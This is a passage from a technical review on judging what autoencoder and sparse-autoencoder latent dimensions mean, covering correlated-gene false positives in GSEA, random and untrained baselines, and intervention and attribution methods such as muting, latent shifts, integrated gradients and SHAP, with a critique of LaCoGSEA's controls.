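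In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) found the same problem in real data. They shuffled the sample labels 10,000 times in each of 202 gene expression datasets, which removes any true association but preserves the correlations between genes. They then selected the genes that differed between the shuffled groups and tested whether any pathway contained more of them than expected by chance. With their strict correction for multiple tests, at most 5% of the shuffles should have produced a significant pathway, but the share was often above 50% and sometimes above 80%. Setting the significance threshold by shuffling whole samples brought the error rate back to its proper level.

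The pathways that appeared most often in shuffled data also tended to appear in the original data. Correlations within pathways were similar across experiments, so the same false positives can recur across studies. Agreement between cohorts is therefore weaker evidence for a pathway than it seems.

Gatti and colleagues tested a method that starts from a list of selected genes, whereas LaCoGSEA uses pre-ranked GSEA, which takes the whole ranking. In *Pre-ranked GSEA is hugely anticonservative but can be fixed*, Abeysekera and Smyth (2026) call pre-ranked GSEA "spectacularly anti-conservative" when genes are correlated, for the reason above, and offer a version of CAMERA that accepts a ranked list. Their conference abstract reports simulations but no error rates, so the size of the problem in LaCoGSEA's setting is still unknown.

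More samples would not solve this problem. If a latent dimension were unrelated to every gene, adding samples would shrink all the chance correlations by about the same factor. The genes of a pathway would still lie close together in the ranking, and the enrichment scores would stay about the same. Correcting for multiple tests is not enough either, because the correction starts from p-values that are too small. In the 100-gene example, a nominal p-value below 0.001 would occur by chance 18% of the time.

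### Why LaCoGSEA's noise control found nothing

As a control, Zheng and Bryson replaced the expression data with synthetic Gaussian noise and repeated the analysis with both the autoencoder and PCA. Neither method yielded any significant pathways. Zheng and Bryson conclude that the autoencoder's high pathway count reflects real biology "rather than false-positive inflation".

This would follow if the noise differed from gene expression only in lacking the biology, but ordinary Gaussian noise is also independent from gene to gene. Its average correlation is zero, so the factor $1 + (m-1)\bar\rho$ equals 1 for every pathway, and a test that assumes independent genes works as intended. If Zheng and Bryson used noise of this kind, their control removed the correlations that cause the false positives. It shows that the software does not produce spurious pathways when genes are independent, which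 is useful, but the main concern is false positives when genes are correlated.

A better control keeps the real expression matrix and shuffles the latent values across samples. This preserves each dimension's distribution and the correlations between genes, and removes only the link between the latent values and gene expression. Any pathway that GSEA then identifies as enriched is a false positive. Retraining the network on noise generated with the genes' real correlations would not measure false positives, because the network would learn those correlations and its dimensions would truly be associated with pathways.

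### Random directions

Shuffling is still a weak test, because a latent dimension is computed from the genes and almost certainly correlates with some of them. A harder test is whether the network's dimensions do better than arbitrary ones.

An arbitrary dimension does surprisingly well. Let $z = w^\top x$, where the features are standardised and the weights are independent random numbers with variance 1. Writing the covariance matrix in terms of its principal components $v_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ gives

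$$\operatorname{Cov}(x, z) = \Sigma w = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k^\top w)\,v_k.$$

The numbers $v_k^\top w$ are random and have the same typical size for every component, so each component contributes to the variance of the gene scores, on average, in proportion to the square of its eigenvalue. If the first three components explain 10%, 5% and 2% of the variance in the data, their average contributions are in the ratio 100 to 25 to 4. The gene list of a random direction therefore mostly reflects the few largest sources of variation in the cohort. In tumours, these probably include cell division and immune activity, whose genes make up well-known pathways.

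Zhang, Yang and Li (2026), in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, made this comparison for SAEs trained on models of single-cell gene expression. The models were scGPT, pretrained by its developers on 33 million cells, and smaller models that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on about 200,000 cells. Each SAE had 1,024 latent dimensions. As a baseline, they drew 1,024 random directions in the same internal activations and passed the resulting values through a ReLU. They tested the top genes of each dimension against two pathway catalogues.

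| Model and layer | SAE dimensions with an enriched pathway | Random directions with an enriched pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, layer 3 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Trained from scratch, layer 6 | 12.6% | 39.8% |
| scGPT, layer 6 | 40.4% | 43.3% |
| scGPT, layer 12 | 35.1% | 50.5% |

The random directions did at least as well in every case, and three to four times better in the smaller models. Without the last column, an SAE with 40% of its dimensions linked to pathways would look like a success.

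The comparison favors random directions, though. Each SAE allows only 32 of its 1,024 dimensions, about 3%, to be active at once, whereas a random direction is positive for roughly half of the inputs. A random direction therefore follows broad trends that affect many genes, which is the kind of pattern an enrichment test detects. An SAE dimension might respond to one gene or to a rare cell state missing from the catalogues, and it would then count as a failure. The comparison shows that an enrichment rate is poor evidence of what training has achieved, but it does not show that the SAE dimensions are meaningless.

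Zhang and colleagues also trained each SAE twice. Fewer than 5% of the dimensions in scGPT had a counterpart in the second run, and only 0.1% did in the models trained from scratch. Gerasimov and colleagues reported that 52% of dimensions were stable in GPT-2, but they required a cosine similarity above 0.7, while Zhang and colleagues required one above 0.9. Zhang and colleagues also trained on only eight to ten million activations, and more data might have raised their figures considerably, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues.

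### Sequencing depth

Variation in sequencing depth, the number of RNA molecules that the instrument counts in a cell, is partly an artefact, because depth depends on the laboratory procedure as well as on the cell. Depth also affects nearly every gene at once. Zhang and colleagues predicted the models' summaries of each cell from two measures of depth. Depth explained 54% of the variance in the summaries from models trained to predict gene ranks, 87% in those from models trained to predict normalised expression levels, and 17% in those from scGPT.

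Autoencoders can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained several on chromatin accessibility data, which show the parts of the genome that are open for use. They could predict depth from one autoencoder's code with an $R^2$ of 0.98. For another, which received only the presence or absence of each signal, the $R^2$ was 0.52.

A latent dimension that follows depth will correlate with many genes, and their ranking will depend partly on how strongly cells express them. A pathway of highly expressed genes can therefore appear at one end of the list even if its activity doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues checked for this effect in the smaller models by testing 1,801 gene sets along the main axes of the models' predictions. None was enriched after they accounted for each gene's average level and how often the instrument detected it.

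LaCoGSEA uses tissue samples, which have far more RNA per sample than single cells, so sequencing depth should matter less. But the only preprocessing Zheng and Bryson describe is taking the logarithm of the counts or intensities, which does not remove differences in depth. Unless their data were already normalised, they should check whether any latent dimension correlates with the total count per sample.

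Removing everything related to depth would be a mistake, because large or highly active cells contain more RNA. In the chromatin experiments, an autoencoder trained to hide depth succeeded, but it scored only 0.05 for recognising cell types, below the already poor 0.09 and 0.06 of the other two. It is safer to report the correlation with depth next to the gene list.

Simple baselines can also beat a trained network. Zhang and colleagues recorded only which genes were present in each cell, applied PCA to this table, and used the result to predict cell types. This method scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models trained from scratch scored 0.64 to 0.66. Untrained models scored 0.44, about the same as a random projection of the table. In a separate comparison, scGPT scored 0.81 and the presence table scored 0.67, so scGPT's pretraining had added something that the baseline lacked.

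### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random direction replaces the whole latent dimension. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised only part of the SAE and trained the rest. They worked mainly with the language model Gemma-2-2B and SAEs of 73,728 dimensions, and used three baselines:

- a decoder with random vectors that never change;
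- a decoder whose vectors can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values;
- an encoder with random vectors that never change, so that training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

In the interpretability test, a language model read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a dimension and wrote a short description of the dimension. A second copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts activated the dimension. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The other tests measured how well a single dimension predicts a concept such as sentiment (probing) and whether changing latent values alters one fact in the model's output without changing others (causal editing).

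| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The baselines are less random than they sound, so these results are only weak evidence that training hardly matters. The closest matches mostly come from the baseline whose decoder can move and whose encoder is free to learn. A decoder vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction. That is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a completely frozen decoder, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the causal editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62.

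For association scores, the frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines, because a correlation depends on when a latent dimension is active, and the encoder determines that. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder trained. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the dimensions had an interpretability score above 0.7. Probing accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE at the same sparsity. Training the encoder therefore makes a difference, although a random encoder does better than many people would expect.

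Korznikov and colleagues attribute the good probing results partly to the number of dimensions. Among tens of thousands of dimensions, some will match any given concept by chance.

The comparison also depends on the layer and the test. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), trained and control SAEs all had causal editing scores close to 0.5 in the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues examined, so only one layer gave an informative result. The survey also reports that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs in an editing test by Makelov and colleagues on a known circuit in a language model.

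Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover 3,200 known feature directions from artificial data in a 100-dimensional space. When the features differed in frequency, as they do in practice, three of four SAE designs recovered only the most frequent 7% to 9%, yet reconstructed about 71% of the variance. A low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that the latent dimensions correspond to the true factors.

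### When training does show

Other scores clearly separate trained from untrained SAEs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two sets of photographs that people had already labelled. One shows birds, labelled with 312 attributes such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and the other shows everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, recorded whether each SAE dimension was on or off for each photograph, and looked for the dimensions that best matched each label.

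They measured how well a dimension matched a label with the F1 score, which is high only if the dimension is active for most photographs with the label and for few without it. They computed one score for single dimensions and another for groups of up to three. Both scores dropped clearly when they replaced the trained SAE with an untrained one or with random activity. A score based on edited photographs fell almost to zero. Three established measures were less reliable, and one of them was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

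The untrained SAE's matching score rose steadily as the number of dimensions grew from 128 to 4,096, because a larger pool contains more matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore correct even the successful matching scores by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

When they matched labels to the raw latent values instead of the on/off pattern, the trained SAEs hardly beat the untrained one on the bird photographs, and did worse than it with one dimension per label. On the everyday scenes, the raw values worked well. Pearson correlation differs from their matching method but also depends on the size of the latent values, so a correlation study of SAEs should try both the raw values and the on/off pattern.

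Training mattered a lot here but little for Korznikov and colleagues, partly because Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with entirely untrained ones, while every baseline in the other study had trained parts. An SAE with a decoder kept near its initial values might well pass the photograph test too.

The targets that dimensions are matched to also differ. The bird labels existed before anyone trained an SAE, so nobody could adapt them to fit a dimension. A language model that writes a description after seeing a dimension's strongest examples can adapt the description to fit the dimension. The pathway test of Zhang and colleagues allows similar freedom, because a dimension passes if it matches any entry in a large catalogue. An analyst who names a latent dimension from its top genes has even more freedom, because the name need not come from a catalogue.

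The two kinds of test also have different chance scores. Random guessing is right half the time when a test has equal numbers of active and inactive texts. An average bird photograph has about 10% of the attributes, and with 1,024 dimensions, each dimension is active in about 3% of the photographs. An unrelated dimension and attribute therefore have an F1 score of about 0.05, which leaves much more room for training to show an effect. I think the trained encoder and the choice of target matter most, but nobody has separated these explanations by running the same baselines through both kinds of test.

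### Baselines for a correlation study

Most of these comparisons need no new data, and several take only minutes. The table lists what each comparison can show if its result is about the same as the trained autoencoder's.

| Comparison | Explanation if the results match |
|---|---|
| Latent values shuffled across samples | Sampling error and correlated genes |
| Random weighted sums of the genes | The largest sources of variation in the cohort |
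| Untrained encoder with the same layers | The architecture and the data, without any learning |
| Principal components with correlation scores | Linear structure that needs no neural network |
| Depth, laboratory, subtype and age | A known variable that the dimension happens to follow |

The baseline has to go through the same steps as the real analysis, including the search for the best result. If a study reports a pathway's best rank over 64 latent dimensions, the fair comparison is the best rank over 64 random directions. Shuffling the codes among samples 999 times and repeating the analysis each time gives a p-value. If nine shuffles match or beat the real result, the p-value is $(9+1)/(999+1) = 0.01$. Shuffling codes only within groups, such as cancer subtypes, tests whether an association goes beyond the differences between those groups.

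An encoder with random weights can still preserve much of the information in its input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a randomly initialised encoder in an image network is "closer to invertible than it might appear". Strong correlations between genes and an untrained code are therefore normal, and only the difference between these correlations and those of the trained code reflects learning. Several random starts are needed to see how much that difference varies.

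The analyst should compute the final scores on samples held out from training and keep all samples from one patient on the same side of the split, as Zhang and colleagues did with their tissue donors. A test that accounts for correlation between genes, such as CAMERA, can then replace pre-ranked GSEA.

LaCoGSEA's count of 138 cancer signatures in SCAN-B would be a good first result to test against random directions. The test requires no training, since it only runs as many random directions as the autoencoder has latent dimensions through the same pipeline. If this also yielded about 138 signatures, the count would be due to the properties of breast tumours and the enrichment test rather than to the autoencoder.

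## Interventions on inputs and latent dimensions

A latent dimension can outperform random directions on held-out samples and still correlate with genes that the network does not use. Researchers test which genes the network uses by changing one input or latent value and recomputing whatever depends on it. The result depends on which value they change and what they measure afterwards.

| What changes | What the analyst measures | What the result shows |
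|---|---|---|
| One input feature | A latent value | What the encoder reads |
| One latent value | The rebuilt features | What the decoder writes |
| One input feature | A rebuilt feature | The combined effect of encoder and decoder |
| One latent value | The reconstruction error | How much the dimension matters, but not what it means |

None of these tests directly answers the third of the original questions, what varies together in the data.

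### Setting a latent dimension to zero

Huang and Zhang interpret the factors of their personality VAE by "muting" them. They encode the questionnaire answers, set one latent factor to zero for everyone, and decode. For each item, they then compute how far the correlation between the original and the rebuilt answers has fallen:

$$\Delta_{jk} = \operatorname{corr}(x_j, \hat{x}_j) - \operatorname{corr}\big(x_j, \hat{x}_j^{(z_k = 0)}\big).$$

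Zero is a reasonable replacement value for a latent dimension in a VAE, because training pulls each dimension towards a mean of zero. In a plain autoencoder, zero might be an extreme value, so the dimension's mean would be safer.

The shorter survey had 19,719 respondents and 50 items, and the VAE had ten latent factors. Muting one factor lowered the correlation for "I get upset easily" by 0.55 and for "I seldom feel blue" by 0.17. The drops for the other eight items written to measure neuroticism were between these two values, and no other item dropped by more than about 0.1. The factors for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness were as clearly separated, each matching exactly the ten items for its trait. Muting X1, a stable but puzzling factor, noticeably affected only "I feel little concern for others", whose correlation fell by 0.17.

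For each of these four factors, the ten items with the highest correlations were the same ten identified by muting, so the two methods agreed on all 40 items. Huang and Zhang do not report a general agreement rate. The comparison is also rough, because they computed the correlations after a varimax rotation and matched them over ten runs, whereas the muting scores come from one run.

Agreement was likely in these data. Suppose the decoder is linear, the factors are independent, and the residuals are uncorrelated with the code. If an item has a correlation of $\rho$ with the muted factor and $R$ with its own reconstruction, then

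$$\Delta = R - \sqrt{R^2 - \rho^2}.$$

The average $R$ in this network was about 0.75. At that value, correlations of 0.7 and 0.3 give muting scores of 0.48 and 0.06. Muting therefore ranks equally well reconstructed items in the same order as their absolute correlations, but makes weak associations look weaker. The conditions roughly hold here, since the seven stable factors had pairwise correlations of at most 0.10, and Huang and Zhang conclude that the 50 items are mostly linearly related to the factors.

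They believe the 240 items of the longer survey are less linear, which would make a comparison there more informative, but they interpret those factors only by muting. When they allowed 14 factors, they used muting to identify five as noise-like, meaning that no item lost more than 0.1 and fewer than five items belonged to the factor.

Muting also discards the sign. "I am relaxed most of the time" appears in the neuroticism list with a score of 0.29, next to "I get stressed out easily" with 0.49, although the two should move in opposite directions. LaCoGSEA's two-ended gene lists depend on the sign.

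### Moving a latent dimension up and down

Shifting a latent value keeps the sign. Chow, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting drug polypharmacology from cell morphology readouts using variational autoencoder latent space*, trained VAEs on measurements that the program CellProfiler had extracted from images of lung cancer cells treated with 1,571 compounds at six doses. The 588 measurements described the cells' size, structure, texture and brightness, and the code had ten dimensions. To interpret dimension $k$, they set it to three standard deviations above zero, kept the other nine at zero, and decoded. They repeated this at three standard deviations below zero and subtracted the second result from the first:

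$$\delta_{jk} = g_j(3e_k) - g_j(-3e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is a code with 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. With a linear decoder, this is six times the decoder weight.

They grouped the resulting differences by fluorescent stain and part of the cell. In one type of VAE, many dimensions emphasised particular combinations of stain and cell part. For example, one mainly affected the mitochondrial stain measured in the nucleus, and another affected the DNA stain in the cytoplasm. All ten dimensions of this VAE were active, whereas five of the ten in another type encoded little.

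The procedure misses two kinds of dependence that Pearson correlation can also miss. If a measurement depends on $z_k^2$, its values at 3 and −3 are equal and the difference is zero. If it depends on the product of two latent dimensions, changing one has no effect while the other is held at zero. An analyst can detect both by starting from the codes of many real samples, moving one dimension in small steps, and plotting the results.

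Moving each of LaCoGSEA's 64 dimensions up and down from one starting code would take only 128 passes through the decoder. Comparing the gene rankings from these shifts with the rankings by correlation would give an agreement rate for every dimension.

### Decoder decomposition

Fluid dynamics has a harder version of the naming problem, because the input features are measurements at grid points, which have no meaning individually. Mo, Traverso and Magri (2024), in *Decoder decomposition for the analysis of the latent space of nonlinear autoencoders*, therefore relate latent dimensions to known flow structures. They first apply proper orthogonal decomposition, the name for PCA in their field, to the original data. Its components, called modes, describe patterns such as vortices that detach from alternate sides of an object. They then write the decoder's output as a sum of these modes and measure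 how strongly each mode's coefficient $B_m$ responds to each latent dimension:

$$\epsilon_{km} = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial B_m}{\partial z_k}\right|.$$

They move the latent value slightly in both directions at every observed time step, decode the results, project the change in the output onto the modes, and average the absolute value of the projected change.

Decoder decomposition differs from an association score because it uses the absolute value of the decoder's slope. For independent Gaussian latent dimensions, the correlation follows the decoder's average signed slope. If $B_m = z_k^2$ and $z_k$ is standard normal, the average slope is 0 but the average absolute slope is 1.60, so decoder decomposition would detect a U-shaped relationship that the correlation misses.

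The algorithm divides each slope by the standard deviation of the latent dimension, but multiplying would make more sense, because the product stays the same when the dimension is rescaled. Dividing makes the ranking depend even more on the dimension's arbitrary scale than using the slope alone would.

Mo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated flow past a cylinder, using 720 snapshots of 25,800 grid points each. An autoencoder with two latent dimensions reproduced the flow well. Among the first four modes, one dimension contributed most to the second, and the other mainly to the first, third and fourth. Both dimensions were necessary, so neither corresponded to a single flow structure.

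The second test used 420,000 snapshots from 64 pressure sensors on a blunt object in a wind tunnel, and an autoencoder with 28 latent dimensions. Dimensions 13 and 28 had the largest effect on the two modes that represent vortex shedding. When Mo and colleagues set the other 26 to zero, the output kept the frequencies of these two modes but lost the frequency of a separate pulsation of the vortex core. This is good evidence that they had selected the right dimensions.

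They also report that two modes contained over 99% of the energy in the filtered output. This is weaker evidence, because a linear decoder without constant offsets would produce exactly two modes whichever two latent dimensions they had left to vary.

### Attributing a latent value to the inputs

The simplest test of an encoder is to change one gene's value and encode the sample again. Claye and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders, one gene at a time. Gradients are faster if the encoder is differentiable, but the gradient at one point can mislead. In the five-sample example from the first section, $z_1 = \max(0, A - 2)$. Sample 1 has $A = 1$, so the gradient is zero, even though raising A to its average of 3 would raise $z_1$ from 0 to 1.

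Integrated gradients solve this by adding up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the sample $x$. Janizek, Spiro and colleagues (2023), in *PAUSE*, give the formula for gene $j$ and latent dimension $k$:

$$\phi_{jk}(x) = (x_j - x_j')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores of all genes add up to $f_k(x) - f_k(x')$, a property called completeness. With the average sample as the baseline, A scores −1, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the five samples, while B and C always score 0.

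To get one ranking for the whole dataset, Janizek and colleagues average the absolute scores over samples:

$$\Phi_{jk} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[|\phi_{jk}(x)|\big].$$

In the example this gives 1.0 for A and 0 for B, although B has a correlation of 0.85 with $z_1$. Without the absolute value, A's score would be 0.2, because positive and negative scores would partly cancel. Taking the absolute value again discards the sign. For a linear encoder with the average sample as the baseline, the global score is the size of the gene's weight times its average absolute deviation from the mean. The score therefore describes the filter, and a suppressor can rank high.

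The calculation takes more computation than correlation. For LaCoGSEA's largest dataset, it would require about 95 million gradients with 64 dimensions, 7,429 samples and 200 steps along each path, so an analyst might use a random subset of the samples.

SHAP also works with a latent dimension as the output. Cai, Apolinário and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic augmentation of cancer cell line multi-omic datasets using unsupervised deep learning*, used it on MOSA, a VAE that combines seven kinds of data on 1,523 cancer cell lines into 200 latent dimensions. They used a gradient-based version of SHAP, which gives a score for every feature, latent dimension and sample. They added up the absolute scores over the latent dimensions and averaged over the $N$ samples:

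$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{200}\big|\phi_{jk}(x_n)\big|.$$

The highest-ranked metabolite was 1-methylnicotinamide. In the measured data, its level was associated with a cell state that can make tumours more mobile and resistant to drugs. The ranking reflects influence on the code as a whole, so it does not show which dimensions a metabolite affects. Leaving out the sum over $k$ gives a separate score for each dimension, and Cai and colleagues provide these scores.

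The sum also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the code rotates each feature's vector of attributions, which preserves its length but not the sum of its absolute entries. After a rotation, a feature that had affected only one dimension, with a score of 1, could affect 200 dimensions with a score of 0.07 each, and its total would rise from 1 to 14. Summing squared scores rather than absolute ones would avoid this.

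Cai and colleagues also used SHAP to explain the reconstructed drug responses. On average, the most important inputs were the drug responses themselves, as expected for a network trained to reproduce its inputs. These SHAP scores are computed across both the encoder and the decoder, so they do not show which latent dimension carried the information.

### PAUSE: attributing the reconstruction error

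Janizek and colleagues use integrated gradients for a second purpose, which is to find out which latent dimensions matter most. They mainly study VAEs in which each latent dimension receives only the genes of one known pathway. The design of the network determines the names, and the open question is which pathways account for the variation in the data. They apply the formula to the reconstruction error $\ell(z) = \|x - g(z)\|^2$, with the latent values as inputs:

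$$\phi_k(z) = (z_k - z_k')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_k}\,d\alpha.$$

The average over samples is the part of the change in error attributed to dimension $k$. It is usually negative, because the latent values reduce the error.

A linear decoder with weights $a_{jk}$ shows how this relates to association scores. If the latent dimensions have mean zero, the baseline is zero and the residuals are uncorrelated with the code, the average attribution is

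$$-\sum_j a_{jk}\operatorname{Cov}(x_j, z_k).$$

Each feature contributes its decoder weight times its covariance with the latent dimension. If the dimensions are also independent, the result is the negative of the variance the dimension explains, which is the closest equivalent to an eigenvalue in PCA.

Janizek and colleagues do not take absolute values here because they expect every attribution to have the same sign, but the signs can differ. Suppose a feature equals 1, the latent values are 2 and −1, and the decoder adds them. The reconstruction is perfect, but the attributions are −2 and +1. The second dimension appears to increase the error because it corrects the excess from the first.

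The PAUSE paper tested its rankings of latent dimensions on three single-cell datasets, with ten splits each. One test replaced the latent dimensions with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the error rose. The other trained new models on only the highest-ranked pathways and measured how quickly the error fell. In both, PAUSE did better than rankings by latent variance, by Kullback–Leibler divergence and by how well a dimension separated treated from untreated cells. The second test is more convincing, because the first closely resembles the calculation behind the scores.

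For LaCoGSEA, measuring each dimension's effect on the reconstruction error would help decide which of the 64 dimensions are worth naming. A dimension that correlates strongly with genes but has almost no effect on the error may only duplicate others.

### Readable information and used information

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network uses information that an analyst can read from it. They trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict hidden gene measurements in single cells. Three numbers per cell and a fixed offset for each gene reproduced most of its predictions. The most important of the three numbers mainly followed sequencing depth.

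They trained a linear probe, a regression that predicts these three numbers from the network's internal activations. The probe had an $R^2$ of 0.87 at the fifth layer. Even in an untrained network the $R^2$ was 0.51, so much of this information was readable without any learning. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that they had found where the network stores the cell's state.

They then took pairs of cells and copied part of one cell's activations into the other. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the activations and $P$ projects onto the chosen directions, the edited activations are

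$$h_a' = h_a + P(h_b - h_a).$$

If the network's predictions depended on those directions, its output for cell $a$ should move towards its output for cell $b$.

| Part of the activations swapped | Share of the output difference transferred |
|---|---|
| The three probe directions | 0.23% |
| Three random directions | 0.53% |
| The full state | 89% |

The probe directions therefore had almost no effect on the output, even though the probe could read the cell state from them.

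Even so, the network may still use the cell state, because the direction that best reads a quantity can differ from the direction in which the activations move when the quantity changes. Suppose two activations are $h_1 = s + d$ and $h_2 = d$, where $s$ is the cell state and $d$ is something else. The probe $h_1 - h_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. If the rest of the network computes $h_1 + h_2 = s + 2d$, its output depends on $s$. But a swap along the probe direction changes $h_1$ and $h_2$ by equal and opposite amounts, so the output stays the same. Changing $h_1$ alone, as a real change in $s$ would, changes the output by the same amount as $h_1$.

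The experiment shows that the state does not affect the output through the probe directions. Zhang and colleagues searched for directions that do transfer the output and, in late layers, found some that transferred even more of it than the full state did. But the same search also succeeded in untrained networks, so it is not an easy solution.

An autoencoder's decoder receives information about a sample only through the code, so there are fewer unobserved paths from input to output. Still, the decoder may reconstruct a gene from a dimension other than the one the gene correlates with.

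### Inputs and codes unlike real samples

Changing the value of one latent dimension alone can create a combination that never occurs in the data. Suppose two standardised, Gaussian latent dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, and an analyst sets the first to 3 and the second to 0. Only about one sample in 20 billion would lie at least this far from the centre of the joint distribution. If the dimensions were independent, about one in 90 would. The decoder was not trained on combinations like the first, so its output there may be meaningless.

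Zhang and colleagues show how large this effect can be. When they removed most connections between genes from a trained Transformer, its advantage over predicting each gene's average fell by 112 percentage points. A network trained without those connections from the start had an advantage only 15 points smaller than the original's. Most of the drop in the trained network therefore came from putting it in an unfamiliar state rather than from removing something it needed.

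Taking small steps from real samples reduces the risk of creating unrealistic ones. Taking replacement values from similar cells, as Claye and colleagues did, also reduces it, although changing one gene in a tightly coordinated pathway can still produce a combination of values that no real cell would have.

### The choice of baseline

Attribution scores compare a sample with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose a linear encoder gives two genes a weight of 1. The first has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With a baseline of zero expression, their global scores are 10 and 1. With the average sample as the baseline and normally distributed values, they are 0.08 and 0.24. The zero baseline favours genes that are always highly expressed, while the average baseline favours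 genes that vary, which are usually the ones an analyst wants to identify when interpreting a latent dimension.

A baseline can even produce high attributions for an input that contains no information. Zhang and colleagues used Transformers that represent each measurement as the sum of two vectors, one for the gene's identity and one for its value. In one control, they randomised the identities every time the network ran, so the identities carried no information. Integrated gradients still assigned them 75% to 95% of the attribution. Because the network adds the two vectors, both have the same gradient, and the split depends on how far each vector is from its baseline.

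Using too few steps along the path also causes error. For scGPT with a baseline of zero vectors, 10 to 20 steps gave completeness errors of 1.3 to 1.66, while 500 steps reduced the error to 0.011 or less. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the output reveals this error.

Interventions also need a comparison with an untrained network, because a large effect can reflect how common a gene is. Zhang and colleagues deleted single genes and averaged the activations over the remaining ones. In untrained networks, a gene's frequency, its expression level and the number of visible genes explained 93% to 96% of the differences in effect. After training, these three factors still explained 27% to 49%.

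### Latent dimensions that compensate for each other

If two latent dimensions carry the same information, changing them one at a time can make both look unimportant. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ both equal $s$, and the decoder rebuilds a feature as $(z_1 + z_2)/2$. Muting either one halves the rebuilt value in every sample but leaves its correlation with the original at 1. By Huang and Zhang's measure, neither dimension has any association with the feature, and the association score for both is 1.

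The squared error would show the loss in this case, but a decoder retrained without $z_1$ could reconstruct the feature perfectly from $z_2$. Muting both dimensions together shows that the pair matters.

Trained networks can also duplicate information across latent dimensions. Mo and colleagues gave an autoencoder three latent dimensions for the cylinder flow, which needs only two. Two of the three contributed equally to each of the first six modes, and Mo and colleagues interpreted this as duplicate information. Huang and Zhang likewise found that VAEs with more dimensions than stable factors often produce correlated factors. An analyst can tell from the correlations between latent dimensions which ones to mute together.

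### Changes in the model and changes in the world

Even a perfectly executed intervention shows only how the network behaves. Editing one gene's value in a data file leaves all the others unchanged, whereas blocking that gene in a living cell may alter hundreds of others. The encoder uses a gene with a high attribution, but that gene may have no influence on the biological process that the latent dimension tracks.

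Chow and colleagues compared decoded predictions from edited codes with real cells. To predict the effect of a drug that acts through two mechanisms, they took the average code of cells treated with drugs that have the first mechanism, subtracted the average code of untreated controls, and added the average code for the second mechanism. They then decoded the result and compared it with cells treated with a drug that has both mechanisms. On average, the VAE's predictions were closer to the real cells than those from shuffled labels or PCA. The five best-predicted combinations generally remained among the best after the researchers removed the relevant drugs from the training data. The test changed all ten latent dimensions at once, so it supports the decoder's predictions but not the interpretation of any single dimension.

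Cai and colleagues have less direct support for their suggestion that the antiparasitic drug Daraprim might be useful against cancer. SHAP ranked Daraprim first among the drugs whose reconstructed responses depended on 1-methylnicotinamide. A second metabolite dataset also linked Daraprim to the relevant metabolic pathway, but both results are correlational, and they call for experiments. For a latent dimension, such an experiment would involve reducing a gene's activity in cells, measuring all the genes again, and encoding the new profile. The change in the latent value would then include the response of the other genes.

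## Published uses and the conclusions drawn from them

An analyst can correlate a latent dimension with a raw input feature, a summary score computed from the inputs, or an outside variable that the network never received. LaCoGSEA uses raw inputs, the expression levels of single genes. Other studies use summary scores or outside variables, and the same coefficient then supports a different conclusion. A strong correlation with a summary score is unsurprising, because a network that reconstructs its inputs well has to keep most of the information in them. A correlation with an outside variable shows that the inputs contain information about that variable, but not how they came to contain it.

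### Cell shape

In *A deep generative model of 3D single-cell organization*, Donovan-Maiye, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE on more than 40,000 three-dimensional microscope images of human stem cells, with dyes marking the outer membrane and the DNA. The VAE had 512 latent dimensions but used fewer than 100. Using cells held out from training, they computed Spearman correlations between these dimensions and summary scores from the same images, such as cell height, cell volume and the total brightness of the DNA dye. Each of these three scores correlated strongly with a different dimension.

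Donovan-Maiye and colleagues warn that one latent dimension may correlate with many cell features because the features are highly correlated with each other. For example, cells in the middle of division are taller and rounder than most others, so a dimension that follows height will probably also correlate with cell division. Naming the dimension after its strongest correlation would hide this. They therefore publish the correlations of the 32 most variable dimensions with all the features.

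They also checked the names with the decoder by moving one dimension at a time from two standard deviations below zero to two above, and the generated cells changed as expected. In a two-dimensional version of the model, they used linear regression to predict 14 measurements of shape and brightness from all the important latent dimensions together. The best codes explained 78% of the variation in the measurements. That result hardly depends on the choice of axes, so it is stronger evidence about the code than any single correlation.

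Donovan-Maiye and colleagues go too far when they take the very low correlations between the 32 dimensions as verifying that the latent space is disentangled. Uncorrelated dimensions can still mix several properties, as they do after a rotation.

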